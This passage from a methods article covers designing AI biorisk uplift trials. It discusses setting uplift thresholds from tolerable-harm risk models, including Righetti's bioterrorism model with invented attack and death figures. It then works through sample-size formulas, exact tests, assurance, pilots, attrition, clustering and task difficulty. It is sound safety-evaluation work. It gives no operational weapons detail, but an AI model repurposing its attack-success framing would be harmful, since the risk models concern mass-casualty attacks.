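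Judgments like these can include evidence that a ratio leaves out, but researchers cannot calculate a sample size from a word like "limited". They also do not fully determine what the developer does. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a proposal from June 2026, points out that Anthropic added protective measures for novel weapons even though it had concluded that its model did not reach CB-2. The proposal would keep the highest thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Each level would then need its own smallest effect, because a rise that justifies closer monitoring may be much smaller than one that justifies withholding a model.

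### Working back from tolerable harm

A risk model replaces "significantly" with a chain of estimates. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that three people a year attempt a biological attack. One in ten of those who can do the laboratory work also gets through everything else, and a completed attack kills 10,000 people. In an average year, an AI system then adds

deaths = attempts × rise in laboratory success × share who complete the rest × deaths per attack

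or 3 × rise × 0.1 × 10,000, which is 3,000 × rise.

Next, someone must decide how much added harm is tolerable without further safeguards. If the limit is 200 expected deaths a year, the threshold is a rise in the success rate of 200 ÷ 3,000, or 6.7 percentage points. This would raise the success rate from the 6.6% base rate to about 13%, a U of 2.0.

The limit of 200 is a value judgment, though the cost of safeguards can inform it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses an American government figure of about $8.75 million for the value of a statistical life, which makes 200 expected deaths equivalent to $1.75 billion. A limit of 200 makes sense if safeguards that remove the added risk would cost the developer and its legitimate users about that much a year. If they cost a tenth as much, the limit falls to 20 deaths and the threshold to a U of 1.1.

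The other inputs are uncertain. Suppose the number of attempts, the share who complete the rest and the deaths per attack each have a 90% range from a third of the central estimate to three times it. If the errors are independent and lognormal (symmetric on a multiplicative scale), the 90% range for the product of the three runs from about 1/6.7 of its central estimate to 6.7 times it.

| Assumption | Threshold rise (points) | Threshold U at a 6.6% base rate |
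|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Dangerous end of the 90% range | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| Safe end of the 90% range | 45 | 7.8 |
| Average over the whole range | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Central estimates, but 1 million deaths per attack | 0.07 | 1.01 |

The same tolerance for harm can therefore give thresholds from barely above 1 to nearly 8. If the limit is on *expected* deaths, the fourth row applies. Its threshold is lower than the first row's because a few very bad possibilities raise the average, so uncertainty about the inputs is a reason to lower the threshold.

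In the last row, where the harm is catastrophic, detecting a U of 1.01 would take well over a million people per arm. A developer that believes those inputs can't clear its model with any uplift trial, and has to base its decision on other evidence or add safeguards by default.

### Righetti's model and its reviewers

Righetti built a much more detailed model for GovAI, a research organisation. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. He multiplies six estimates:

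- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could synthesize a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the deaths that would follow

In his first scenario, a trial finds that AI raises laboratory success among people with science and engineering bachelor's degrees by ten percentage points, from an assumed 1% to 11%. AI also helps them produce attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% intervals are very wide, at roughly 150 to 35,000 deaths without the AI and 1,000 to 305,000 with it.

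Righetti compares this increase with OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition as he quotes it gives the size of a harm but not the probability at which the risk becomes intolerable, so anyone setting a threshold for uplift must still decide what probability of such harm is tolerable.

He calculates harm from uplift, whereas setting a threshold requires starting with a limit on harm and calculating the uplift it allows. If a rise of ten percentage points adds 12,000 expected deaths and harm grows in proportion, a limit of 200 deaths allows a rise of only 0.17 points from his 1% base rate, which is a U of about 1.2. This estimate is crude because his scenario also assumes that AI doubles laboratory success among people with PhDs in laboratory biology and doubles the rate at which less qualified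 people attempt attacks.

In the model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only laboratory success among science graduates rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. The invented example above held the number of attempts fixed, so its threshold is too high if a capable AI system also leads more people to try.

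To check his estimates, Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, to make their own. He advised them to spend about five hours on the task. They gave a range for each input, saw the model's resulting estimate, and could then give a different final estimate. Afterwards they read summaries of one another's reasoning and could revise their estimates.

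The median expert thought the first scenario would raise expected deaths from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. With the same limit of 200 deaths and crude scaling, that increase of 2,000 gives a threshold of one percentage point, or a U of 2. Righetti's own figures gave a U of 1.2, and both thresholds are far below 5.

Agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering. He acknowledges the danger of anchoring and contrasts his review with a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), whose 46 experts and 22 superforecasters did not see his estimates. In his review, some individuals' 90% ranges did not overlap. In the larger survey, answers clustered at two extremes on a question underlying the chance of an epidemic, so a median there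 would describe a view few people held.

Experts are best placed to estimate inputs such as the number of capable people. If researchers instead ask them how much uplift would be too much, each answer mixes a forecast with a personal view of tolerable harm, and when experts disagree, nobody can tell which of the two is the cause.

### Comparison with known help

Another approach is to compare AI's help with help that people already understand. Researchers in other fields call such a reference point an anchor. *Is a Mean Difference of 0.46 Relevant?* (2023), a study of the smallest difference that matters in ratings of how websites look, cites work by Anvari and Lakens on anchor-based methods. These methods tie a change on a scale to something people can judge for themselves.

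The control arm of every uplift study provides one reference point. Anthropic uses the internet as its control because it is the most accessible alternative to an AI system. Another arm, with a familiar kind of help, could show what a given U means. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with the internet, 9% with the internet and a good textbook, and 40% with an expert tutor (invented figures). The textbook has a U of about 1.4 and the tutor a U of about 6. Few people would restrict the textbook, but many would object to providing the tutor to anyone who asked, so the smallest effect that matters probably lies between the two.

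The comparison is imperfect because a tutor teaches a handful of people and may notice that one of them is dangerous, while an AI system can teach millions at once. The same U could therefore produce many more attacks, so a threshold based on a tutor is best treated as an upper limit.

Developers also base thresholds on expert performance when they test models without human participants. For a virology test with images, Anthropic set the threshold at the average expert score of 22.1%. Its earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that score, so the test could no longer distinguish a worrying model from its predecessors. For a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, the threshold was matching or beating experts on more than 80%. These comparisons measure how much a model knows relative to an expert, which may be very different from how much it helps a novice.

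### Testing a threshold of U = 5

Vaccaro and colleagues use U = 5 as an example threshold, which matches Anthropic's upper limit for Opus 4, though they do not say whether they took it from there. The invented risk model, which sets a limit of 200 added deaths a year, shows how much outcomes can differ for the same ratio.

| Control rate → AI rate | U | Rise (points) | Added expected deaths per year |
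|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 5% | 5 | 4 | 120 |
| 6.6% → 13.2% | 2 | 6.6 | about 200 |
| 6.6% → 33% | 5 | 26 | about 790 |
| 10% → 50% | 5 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 50% → 60% | 1.2 | 10 | 300 |

A fivefold increase stays within the limit when it starts from 1% but exceeds it six times over when it starts from 10%. The last row, with a U of 1.2, also exceeds the limit, even though researchers who planned a study around U = 5 would treat that value as negligible.

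There is still a good argument for ratios. If an attack requires several independent steps, multiplying the success rate on one step by five multiplies the success rate of the whole attack by five. Percentage points do not carry over in this way. Added harm is then the harm that already exists multiplied by (U − 1), which gives a simple formula for the threshold:

threshold U = 1 + (tolerable added harm ÷ existing harm)

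Choosing U = 5 therefore means tolerating added harm of up to four times the existing level. That may be reasonable if the existing harm is tiny. With Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year, it would mean accepting up to 8,000 more each year, assuming everyone who might attempt an attack received the same uplift. Limiting the increase to 200 deaths a year would require a threshold of U = 1.1.

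A threshold of 5 is easier to defend when the proxy task exaggerates real uplift. Writing a plan requires no laboratory skill or access to materials, so AI may help much more with the plan than with the attack. If the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 were four times as large in the trial as in reality, a real threshold of 2 would correspond to a trial threshold of 5. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world and describes using a similar threshold for them as conservative. However, nobody has measured the size of the exaggeration.

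A study plan can avoid much of this trouble by stating the threshold as a rise in percentage points, giving the control rate it assumes, and deciding in advance what to do if the control arm does much better or worse than expected.

### When nobody in the control arm succeeds

Vaccaro and colleagues use a "novel-capability flag" for an infinite U. Their example is a novice who knows nothing about gene synthesis and whose true success rate without AI is zero. In a small study, chance alone can trigger the flag even when the true rate is above zero.

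Suppose AI makes no difference and the true success rate is p in both arms, each with n people. The chance of no successes in the control arm is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one in the AI arm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a false flag is the product of the two. The table also shows the highest control success rate compatible with zero successes (a one-sided 95% limit) and the number of successes in the AI arm needed for P < 0.05 on a one-sided exact test.

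| People per arm | False flag, true rate 6.6% | False flag, true rate 1% | Highest compatible control rate | AI successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24% | 7% | 31% | 4 |
| 25 | 15% | 17% | 11% | 5 |
| 76 | 0.6% | 25% | 3.9% | 5 |

Vaccaro and colleagues' list of past trials includes arms of 8 and 25 people. At the 6.6% base rate, a system that provides no uplift would be flagged about one time in four with 8 people per arm, and about one time in seven with 25. Larger arms do not always reduce these false flags. If the true rate is 1%, false flags are most common with about 70 people per arm, because the control arm then has about a 50% chance of having no successes.

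The flag can also fail to appear when it should. Suppose AI raised the success rate from 0.5% to 20%, which is a true U of 40. In about 32% of studies with 76 control participants, at least one of those participants would succeed by luck, and the measured U would be finite.

A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each arm, which makes U finite but somewhat arbitrary. With 25 people per arm, two successes with AI and none without it would give a U of exactly 5, enough to meet the example threshold. But if AI had no effect, both successes would still fall in the AI arm about a quarter of the time.

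The flag works better as a trigger for a larger study than as a finding. A single success with AI against none without it takes little effort to follow up and could be the first sign of a serious change. But the added harm may be small even though the ratio is infinite. In the invented model, a rise from 0% to 1% adds 30 expected deaths a year, far fewer than a rise from 10% to 50%. The number of people who might go from no chance of success to some chance is a stronger reason for concern than the ratio, and an estimate of that number belongs in the risk model.

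### How proxy tasks and participants change the threshold

The meaning of a threshold depends on how much of the dangerous activity the proxy task covers. If an attack had five independent steps and AI multiplied success on each by 1.38, the total uplift would be about 5. Researchers who studied only one step and set their threshold at U = 5 would then dismiss a result that should alarm them. They could also overestimate the danger, because a large uplift on an easy step does little for someone who is certain to fail at the next one. Righetti's interviewees doubted that any single step blocks every attack, so his scenarios combine several capabilities.

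Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test whether a proxy task is a valid stand-in for a dangerous one. Researchers would rate both tasks on 18 features, such as complexity, expertise and materials, and calculate how similar they are. They would also measure uplift on pairs of tasks and check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other. For a hypothetical pair with a similarity of 0.78, their formula gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

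Vaccaro and colleagues present these values as illustrations, and the standard they imply is weak. A proxy counts as valid if its uplift correlates at 0.25 or more with uplift on the target, so a valid proxy may account for only about 6% of the variation in target uplift. With the same values, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. Validation also requires measuring uplift on target tasks, and researchers cannot safely run the most important of these tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with tasks similar to the proxy and extending the findings from there.

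Even if uplift on the proxy correlated perfectly with uplift on the target across systems, researchers could not set a threshold without knowing whether a U of 5 on the proxy corresponds to 1.5 or to 10 on the target. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how measured uplift translates into the real world and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

The choice of participants matters as much as the task. Righetti assumes that about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology have the means to attempt an attack and that 20% of them could synthesize a virus. For people with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, he assumes 20 million and 1%. He also assumes that a capable PhD is ten times as likely to try. Under his central estimates, doubling the PhDs' success rate would add about four times as much risk as doubling the bachelor's graduates'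 rate. But raising the success rate by one percentage point would add about five times as much risk among the bachelor's graduates as among the PhDs.

Both comparisons come from the same model, so a threshold should be lower for experts if it is stated as a ratio and lower for novices if it is stated in percentage points. Anthropic's ratio threshold was lower for experts, although its expert trial concerned a different kind of threat. Results for one group do not transfer to the other, and a trial that finds little uplift among novices could miss an AI model that removes the last obstacle for a trained biologist.

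The threshold also has to account for users improving with practice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well participants use AI today with how well they would use the same model after several years of practice. Safety decisions usually concern the later performance, particularly for models that a developer cannot recall. If practice would raise U from 1.5 to 2, a study run at launch has to use a threshold of 1.5 to guard against an eventual U of 2.

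The comparison group also changes over time. For its ASL-3 assessments, Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. This fixed baseline is artificial, because someone planning an attack today can use newer tools, but it keeps small increases from accumulating unnoticed. If each new model were compared only with the one before it, three in a row could each have a U of 1.7, well below a threshold of 5, while together multiplying the original success rate by 4.9.

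## Calculating how many participants are needed

Once a team has fixed its threshold, alpha and power, it needs only the success rate it expects in the control arm to calculate the sample size for a study with a pass-or-fail outcome. The formula is short and easy to apply. The main difficulty is the control rate, which the team has to guess.

### The formula for success rates

Let p₁ be the success rate in the control arm and p₂ the rate in the AI arm if uplift is exactly at the threshold. The number of people in each arm is

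n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- z_α is the number of standard errors by which the observed difference must exceed zero to count as significant: 1.96 for a two-sided alpha of 0.05, 1.645 for a one-sided 0.05, and 2.81 for a two-sided 0.005.
- z_β is a margin for bad luck. Half of all studies observe a difference smaller than the true one, so the true difference has to lie well beyond the cut-off. A margin of 1.645 standard errors gives 95% power, and 0.84 gives 80%.
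- The square brackets hold the variance of a single pass-or-fail result in each arm, added together.
- p₂ − p₁ is the difference that the study must detect. Because the formula squares it, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

For a doubling from the 6.6% base rate, at 95% power and a two-sided alpha of 0.05, the calculation runs:

1. p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 2 × 0.066 = 0.132
2. variances: 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868 = 0.17622
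3. squared difference: 0.066² = 0.004356
4. squared sum of the z-values: (1.960 + 1.645)² = 12.995
5. n = 12.995 × 0.17622 ÷ 0.004356 = 525.7, or 526 people per arm

The table repeats this for other values of U and other error rates.

| Uplift to detect | 95% power, two-sided 0.05 | 80% power, two-sided 0.05 | 95% power, one-sided 0.05 | 95% power, two-sided 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 5 (6.6% → 33%) | 53 | 32 | 44 | 81 |
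| U = 3 (6.6% → 19.8%) | 165 | 100 | 137 | 251 |
| U = 2 (6.6% → 13.2%) | 526 | 318 | 438 | 802 |
| U = 1.5 (6.6% → 9.9%) | 1,800 | 1,088 | 1,500 | 2,746 |

The required sample size depends far more on the threshold U than on the error rates. Raising power from 80% to 95% increases the sample by about two thirds, and lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 increases it by about half, whereas lowering the threshold from U = 5 to U = 2 multiplies it by ten. Meeting the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues propose takes about 17% fewer participants with a one-sided test than with a two-sided one.

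Textbooks print slightly different versions of this formula. The one above appears in a study of hospital prescribing, *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, use the average of the two rates in the alpha term, because both arms share one rate under the null hypothesis. Their version gives 57, 530 and 1,804 people per arm for U of 5, 2 and 1.5. An example from orthopedics provides a check on the formula above. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that detecting a change from 5% to 10% with 80% power requires 433 patients per arm, and the formula gives 432.

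Solving the same equation for effect size gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with its stated power. With 76 people per arm, 95% power and a two-sided alpha of 0.05, it is a U of about 4.2. A smaller observed effect can still be statistically significant, though readers sometimes assume it can't. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that at 80% power, an estimate about 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect reaches significance. At 95% power, the figure is about 54%.

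### The formula for scores

Many uplift studies grade a plan or a test instead of recording success or failure. For two average scores the formula that Hickey and colleagues give is

n = 2 × σ² × (z_α + z_β)² ÷ (μ₂ − μ₁)²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores in the two arms and σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, assumed equal in both. Dividing the difference by σ gives the standardized effect d, and the formula shortens to n = 2(z_α + z_β)² ÷ d². At 95% power and a two-sided alpha of 0.05, a d of 0.5 takes 104 people per arm, a d of 0.3 takes 289, and a d of 0.2 takes 650.

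A threshold stated as U does not fix d. If the control arm averages 25 points, doubling the score means a rise of 25 points, which is a d of 1.25 when the standard deviation is 20 points and 0.63 when it is 40. The sample needed is 17 per arm in one case and 67 in the other. A team planning around a ratio of scores therefore has to estimate the spread as well as the control average. (Allowing for the fact that the study must also estimate σ adds about one person per arm.)

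Comparisons between groups of participants require even more participants. To test whether AI helps experts more than novices, researchers estimate AI's effect in each group and compare the two estimates. Each estimate uses half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. According to Guideline 9 of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, such an interaction therefore needs about four times the sample of a main effect. This assumes that the gap between AI's effects on experts and novices is as large as the overall effect, which is optimistic.

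### When successes are few

The formula assumes the observed difference follows a smooth, symmetrical bell curve. With 53 people and a 6.6% success rate, the control arm will produce about 3.5 successes on average, and sometimes none. Counts this small have a lopsided distribution and change only in whole steps, so a bell curve approximates them poorly.

Fisher's exact test avoids the bell-curve approximation. It takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would put so many of them in the AI arm. Hong and colleagues preregistered the ordinary z-test, which relies on the approximation, and sized their trial for it. Because there were too few successes for the z-test, they switched to Fisher's test in an analysis plan completed before anyone knew which participants had used AI.

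Fisher's exact test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the nominal level even when counts are small, but the actual rate can be well below that level. If five of 76 control participants succeed, twelve successes among 76 AI users give a one-sided P of 0.060 and thirteen give 0.038. No possible result gives exactly 0.05, so significance at the 5% level requires thirteen. If both arms have a 6.6% success rate, a one-sided test at a nominal 5% gives a false alarm only about 2.5% of the time. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes this conservatism mainly to the jumps between possible results.

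The reduction in false alarms also lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. The exact figures below come from adding up the probabilities of every pair of counts that would reach significance.

| Design, alpha 0.05 | Power by the formula | Power with Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| U = 5, 53 per arm, two-sided | 95% | 92% |
| U = 5, 44 per arm, one-sided | 95% | 91% |
| U = 5, 32 per arm, two-sided | 80% | 69% |
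| U = 2, 76 per arm, one-sided | 39% | 29% |

The design in the first row needs about 60 people per arm, rather than 53, to get back to 95% power. For U = 2 at 95% power, a standard correction for small counts raises the requirement from 526 to about 560. The correction matters less there because a study that large would produce dozens of successes.

A team can also choose a less conservative test than Fisher's. *Unconditional* exact tests (Barnard's is the best known) do not treat the total number of successes as fixed, so they consider more possible results. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* describes them as generally less conservative and more powerful than Fisher's. When *A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* compared five tests, Fisher's had the lowest power and Barnard's the second lowest.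 The three more powerful tests included approximate ones, which can exceed their nominal alpha when counts are small, so the ranking does not settle which test to use. Whichever test a team picks, it should preregister that test and calculate power for it.

### When the base rate is wrong

For a fixed U, the required sample is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ p₁, because the study needs a certain number of successes. At a 6.6% base rate, the required 526 people per arm produce about 35 control successes, and at a 3% base rate, the required 1,235 produce about 37. If the base rate turns out to be half what the team expected, the study gets half the successes and needs more than twice as many people.

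Hong and colleagues assumed a control rate of 18.8%, nearly three times the rate they observed. Another team making the same assumption would need 143 people per arm to detect U = 2 with 95% power.

| True control rate | People per arm needed for 95% power | Power of the study with 143 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (assumed) | 143 | 95% |
| 12% | 260 | 76% |
| 6.6% | 526 | 47% |
| 3% | 1,235 | 23% |

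The median forecast of 12% was closer to the actual result than the trial's own assumption. But a team that relied on the forecast would still have recruited about half the participants it needed, even though its plan would not have looked careless.

With a threshold in percentage points, a higher control success rate increases the number of participants needed, whereas with a ratio it reduces the number. Detecting a rise of 6.6 points takes about 240 people per arm from a control rate of 1%, 526 from 6.6%, and 1,021 from 18.8%, because results vary more when success is more common. A team using percentage points therefore risks recruiting too few people if the task is easier than expected, while a team using a ratio risks this if the task is harder.

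Even a measured base rate leaves the required sample size uncertain. Five successes in 76 give a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 14.5% for the true rate, and the sample needed for U = 2 falls from about 1,300 per arm at the low end to about 200 at the high end. Hickey and colleagues advise computing several scenarios and, when in doubt, taking the largest sample among them. Few uplift studies could afford 1,300 people per arm, but the calculation is still worth doing because it shows how much the sample a team can afford depends on the task being as easy as the team hopes.

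### What a small pilot can tell

A small pilot study may not provide an estimate of the base rate. With ten people per arm and a true control rate of 6.6%, about half of all pilots would record no successes in the control arm. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and consulted experts, but their protocols still proved much harder for novices than either had suggested. They conclude that a realistic estimate may require larger pilots.

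Pilots are an even worse source of effect sizes. Teams tend to follow up the pilots with exciting results, which the winner's curse inflates most. With 25 people per arm, a result of one success without AI and six with it is just significant (one-sided P = 0.049) and suggests a U of 6. A team that planned around those rates would expect a rise from 4% to 24% and recruit 72 people per arm. If AI in fact only doubled a success rate of 6.6%, the main study would have power of about 27% instead of the planned 95%. *How big a sample do I need?* warns that published effects can be inflated too, because journals prefer positive findings.

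A pilot is useful for exposing problems in the task and showing how people use the AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that its study lacked the power to give statistically significant results. It argues for watching people work with the AI directly, and it identified several points where controls might limit malicious use while allowing beneficial use. Such observations do not depend on a P value, and they are not evidence that uplift is small.

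### Averaging power over what is unknown

Power answers a conditional question: if the base rate and the effect are exactly these, how often will the study succeed? *Assurance* drops the condition by averaging power over a probability distribution for the unknown quantities. *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* credits the idea to O'Hagan and colleagues. In the notation of *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies*, where δ is the true effect and π(δ) the probability given to each value of it,

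assurance(n) = ∫ power(n, δ) × π(δ) dδ

With a few scenarios, the integral is a weighted average of the power in each. Suppose a team gives a 50% chance to a base rate of 6.6%, and 25% each to 3% and 12%. With 526 people per arm, the power to detect U = 2 is 95%, 65% and nearly 100% respectively, so the assurance is 0.5 × 95 + 0.25 × 65 + 0.25 × 100, or about 89%. Raising assurance to 95% takes about 780 people per arm. The average can still obscure lower power in one scenario, since even with 780 people per arm the power is only 82% if the base rate is 3%.

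That example held U at 2 and averaged only over the base rate. Medical researchers usually average over the treatment effect as well, because they mainly want to know whether an expensive trial will find that a drug works. According to *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, researchers have used assurance almost exclusively when the effect in the calculation is an estimate rather than the smallest difference that matters. In a safety study, averaging over beliefs about U would mix the probability that the model is dangerous with the probability that the study would detect the danger. A developer that was 90% sure its model gave no uplift would calculate a very low assurance at any sample size, and might conclude that the trial was not worth running. Safety researchers need to know how often the study would catch a dangerous model, so it is more useful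 to fix U at the threshold and average over everything else.

Someone also has to supply the probabilities. In *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance*, Aloufi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) obtained them for a planned trial called SPEEDY through a formal exercise with the trial's two clinical leads. They then reported the sample size required under each expert's probabilities and under an equal blend of the two. An uplift team could do the same for base rates, so that readers can see how much the sample size depends on one person's optimism.

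### Correcting the sample size during the study

A team can also start with its best guess and correct it using the study's own data. In an *internal pilot*, which Wittes and Brittain proposed in 1990, researchers calculate the sample size as usual, pause partway through the study to re-estimate the uncertain quantities, and then recalculate the sample size. *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study* explains that the participants recruited before the pause stay in the final analysis.

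For pass-or-fail outcomes, researchers usually re-estimate the required sample size from the overall success rate across both arms. They stay blinded to which arm is ahead, so they cannot extend the study because they like an early trend. For example, a team might have planned on an 18.8% control rate and 143 people per arm, then found that 10 of the first 100 participants (50 per arm) succeeded. If U is 2, the overall rate is 1.5 times the control rate, so the control rate is about 6.7% and the study needs 520 people per arm. If AI has made no difference and both rates are 10%, detecting U = 2 would take only 325 per arm, so assuming U = 2 when estimating the control rate errs towards too large a study. Ten successes give only a rough estimate, but it is far better than the original guess.

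Simulation studies such as *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* check that a design of this kind keeps its false-alarm rate and reaches its planned power. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* shows that, even with blinding, researchers who can see a secondary outcome may be able to infer which arm is which if the treatment affects that outcome, and so inflate false alarms on the main one. This concern applies mainly to unscheduled recalculations, so the plan should fix the date of the recalculation, the formula and the largest sample the team can afford.

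Recruiting in waves lets researchers add participants if early results show a low success rate. Hong and colleagues randomized all 153 participants in a single batch and ran them through the same eight weeks, so it was too late to add anyone by the time the low success rate became clear.

### Dropouts and teams

If a fraction x of participants is expected to drop out, dividing the required sample size by 1 − x gives the number to recruit. With 16% attrition, 526 people per arm become 627. Hickey and colleagues say this correction requires that people drop out purely at random. If frustrated novices leave the control arm more often than the AI arm, the result will be biased, and a bigger sample will make it more precise without removing the bias.

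In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants (16%) left early or missed too many sessions. The trial counted them as failures instead of removing them from the sample, so the 6.6% base rate already accounts for dropouts. A team that uses this rate and also enlarges its sample to allow for attrition counts dropouts twice. If 6.6% were instead the success rate among people who stay, counting 16% dropouts as failures would lower it to about 5.5%, and detecting U = 2 would take about 640 people per arm.

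All the formulas so far assume that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. Vaccaro and colleagues allow uplift studies to test teams, and members of a team share ideas and mistakes. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike their results are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With m people in each team, the sample must grow by the *design effect*:

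design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

For teams of four with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so each arm needs 842 people (211 teams) instead of 526. If a team submits one joint result, its members succeed or fail together and the ICC is 1. The study then needs 526 teams per arm, or 2,104 people. Researchers who randomize teams but analyse individuals as independent will overstate their evidence.

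Even a small correlation within groups can noticeably reduce statistical power when the groups are large. In the laboratory trial, each arm worked in its own space and had a morning and an afternoon session, so each group had roughly 38 people. Participants worked independently, which should keep the correlation low. But an ICC of only 0.01, from overheard advice or a shared faulty instrument, would give a design effect of 1.37 and reduce the effective sample size by more than a quarter.

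### Power after the study is over

Researchers often calculate and report a study's power after it produces no significant result. Whether the figure is informative depends on the effect size they use.

A power calculation that uses an effect size chosen in advance and the base rate the study found shows what the study could have detected. Hong and colleagues did this for the core tasks and reported about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which correspond to a U of about 1.9 and 2.7. Those figures look high, since the normal approximation gives 34% and 67%, and an exact calculation for Fisher's test, with 76 people in each arm, gives roughly 24% and 57%. By any of these figures, the trial could easily have missed a doubling. The next team can use them to help choose its sample size.

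"Observed power" is the probability of exceeding the significance cut-off if the true effect equals the one the study found. Under the normal approximation, the P value determines it completely, so it adds no new information. A result with P exactly 0.05 has observed power of 50%, whatever the sample size. For the core tasks, where AI users did slightly worse, observed power is about 2%, which only reflects the high P value. Berg, Christensen and Ried-Larsen (2023) note in *The corruption of power* that researchers typically offer such figures to suggest that a non-significant result reflects too small a sample. But every clearly non-significant result has low observed power, so a low figure is not evidence that the sample was too small.

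*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) illustrates the problem with two hazard ratios, which compare how fast an event occurs in two groups. One is 0.86 with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the other is 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. Both have a P value of 0.71 and observed power of 7%, yet the first result is almost uninformative, while the second all but excludes any effect worth caring about.

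Schmidt and colleagues doubt that even a pre-chosen effect size should be used to interpret a finished study, though they accept using one to plan the next. Power describes how often a design would detect a given effect over many repetitions, while the confidence interval reflects the data the study collected.

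## Gaining power through tasks, measures and study conduct

Few teams can recruit the 526 people per arm needed to detect a doubling from 6.6%. Power also depends on how hard the task is, how finely researchers score it and how many participants do what their arm requires. Improving these often costs less than recruiting more people.

### How hard the task should be

Suppose skill follows a bell curve and AI raises everyone's skill by half a standard deviation. In the table below, only the level of skill that counts as a pass changes from row to row. The last column gives the sample size needed for 95% power at a two-sided alpha of 0.05.

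| What the researchers record | Control rate → AI rate | U | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, very easy task | 95% → 98.4% | 1.04 | 710 |
| Pass, medium task | 50% → 69% | 1.4 | 165 |
| Pass, hard task | 6.6% → 15.7% | 2.4 | 304 |
| Pass, very hard task | 1% → 3.4% | 3.4 | about 970 |
| The skill score itself | – | – | 104 |

AI can barely raise the pass rate if nearly everyone would pass without it, or if the pass mark is so high that nearly everyone fails even though AI improves many people's work. Moving the pass mark also changes U from 1.04 to 3.4, which is another reason to settle on the task before setting a threshold for U.

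Zhang and colleagues ran into the second problem in a coding task called "Evasion", on which LLM users and controls all scored zero. That result could have occurred whether the AI gave no help or got people halfway to a solution.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends tasks with high "resolution", meaning that few or no control participants can complete them. This avoids the problem of easy tasks, but it works only if participants with AI can complete the tasks. By the formula for success rates, detecting a rise from 0% to 20% takes roughly 50 people per arm, while a rise from 0% to 1% takes roughly 1,300.

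The Los Alamos researchers doubt that anyone can cheaply find a task that is both realistic and hard enough. They suggest starting with a realistic task and adding obstacles, such as a short time limit or mislabelled samples. The study may then measure how well AI helps with the added obstacles, which a real attacker might never face.

The materials researchers give the control arm can also affect how much uplift a study finds. In one of Zhang's tasks, Long-Form Virology, every participant received the published paper that the task was based on. Controls scored 58% and LLM users scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed most of the benefit an LLM could have added.

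### Scoring partial progress

With pass-or-fail scoring, someone who gave up on the first day gets the same result as someone who failed at the last step. Researchers can recover some of the lost information by recording *milestones*, which are success criteria partway through a task, or an *ordered progress score*, such as the last step each person completed.

Suppose AI doubles the odds of getting past any given step. Researchers who count only final successes, at a 6.6% base rate, need about 660 people per arm to detect this. A standard formula for ordered outcomes gives about 170 per arm if they instead record five levels of progress and participants spread evenly across them. The formula assumes *proportional odds*, meaning AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step.

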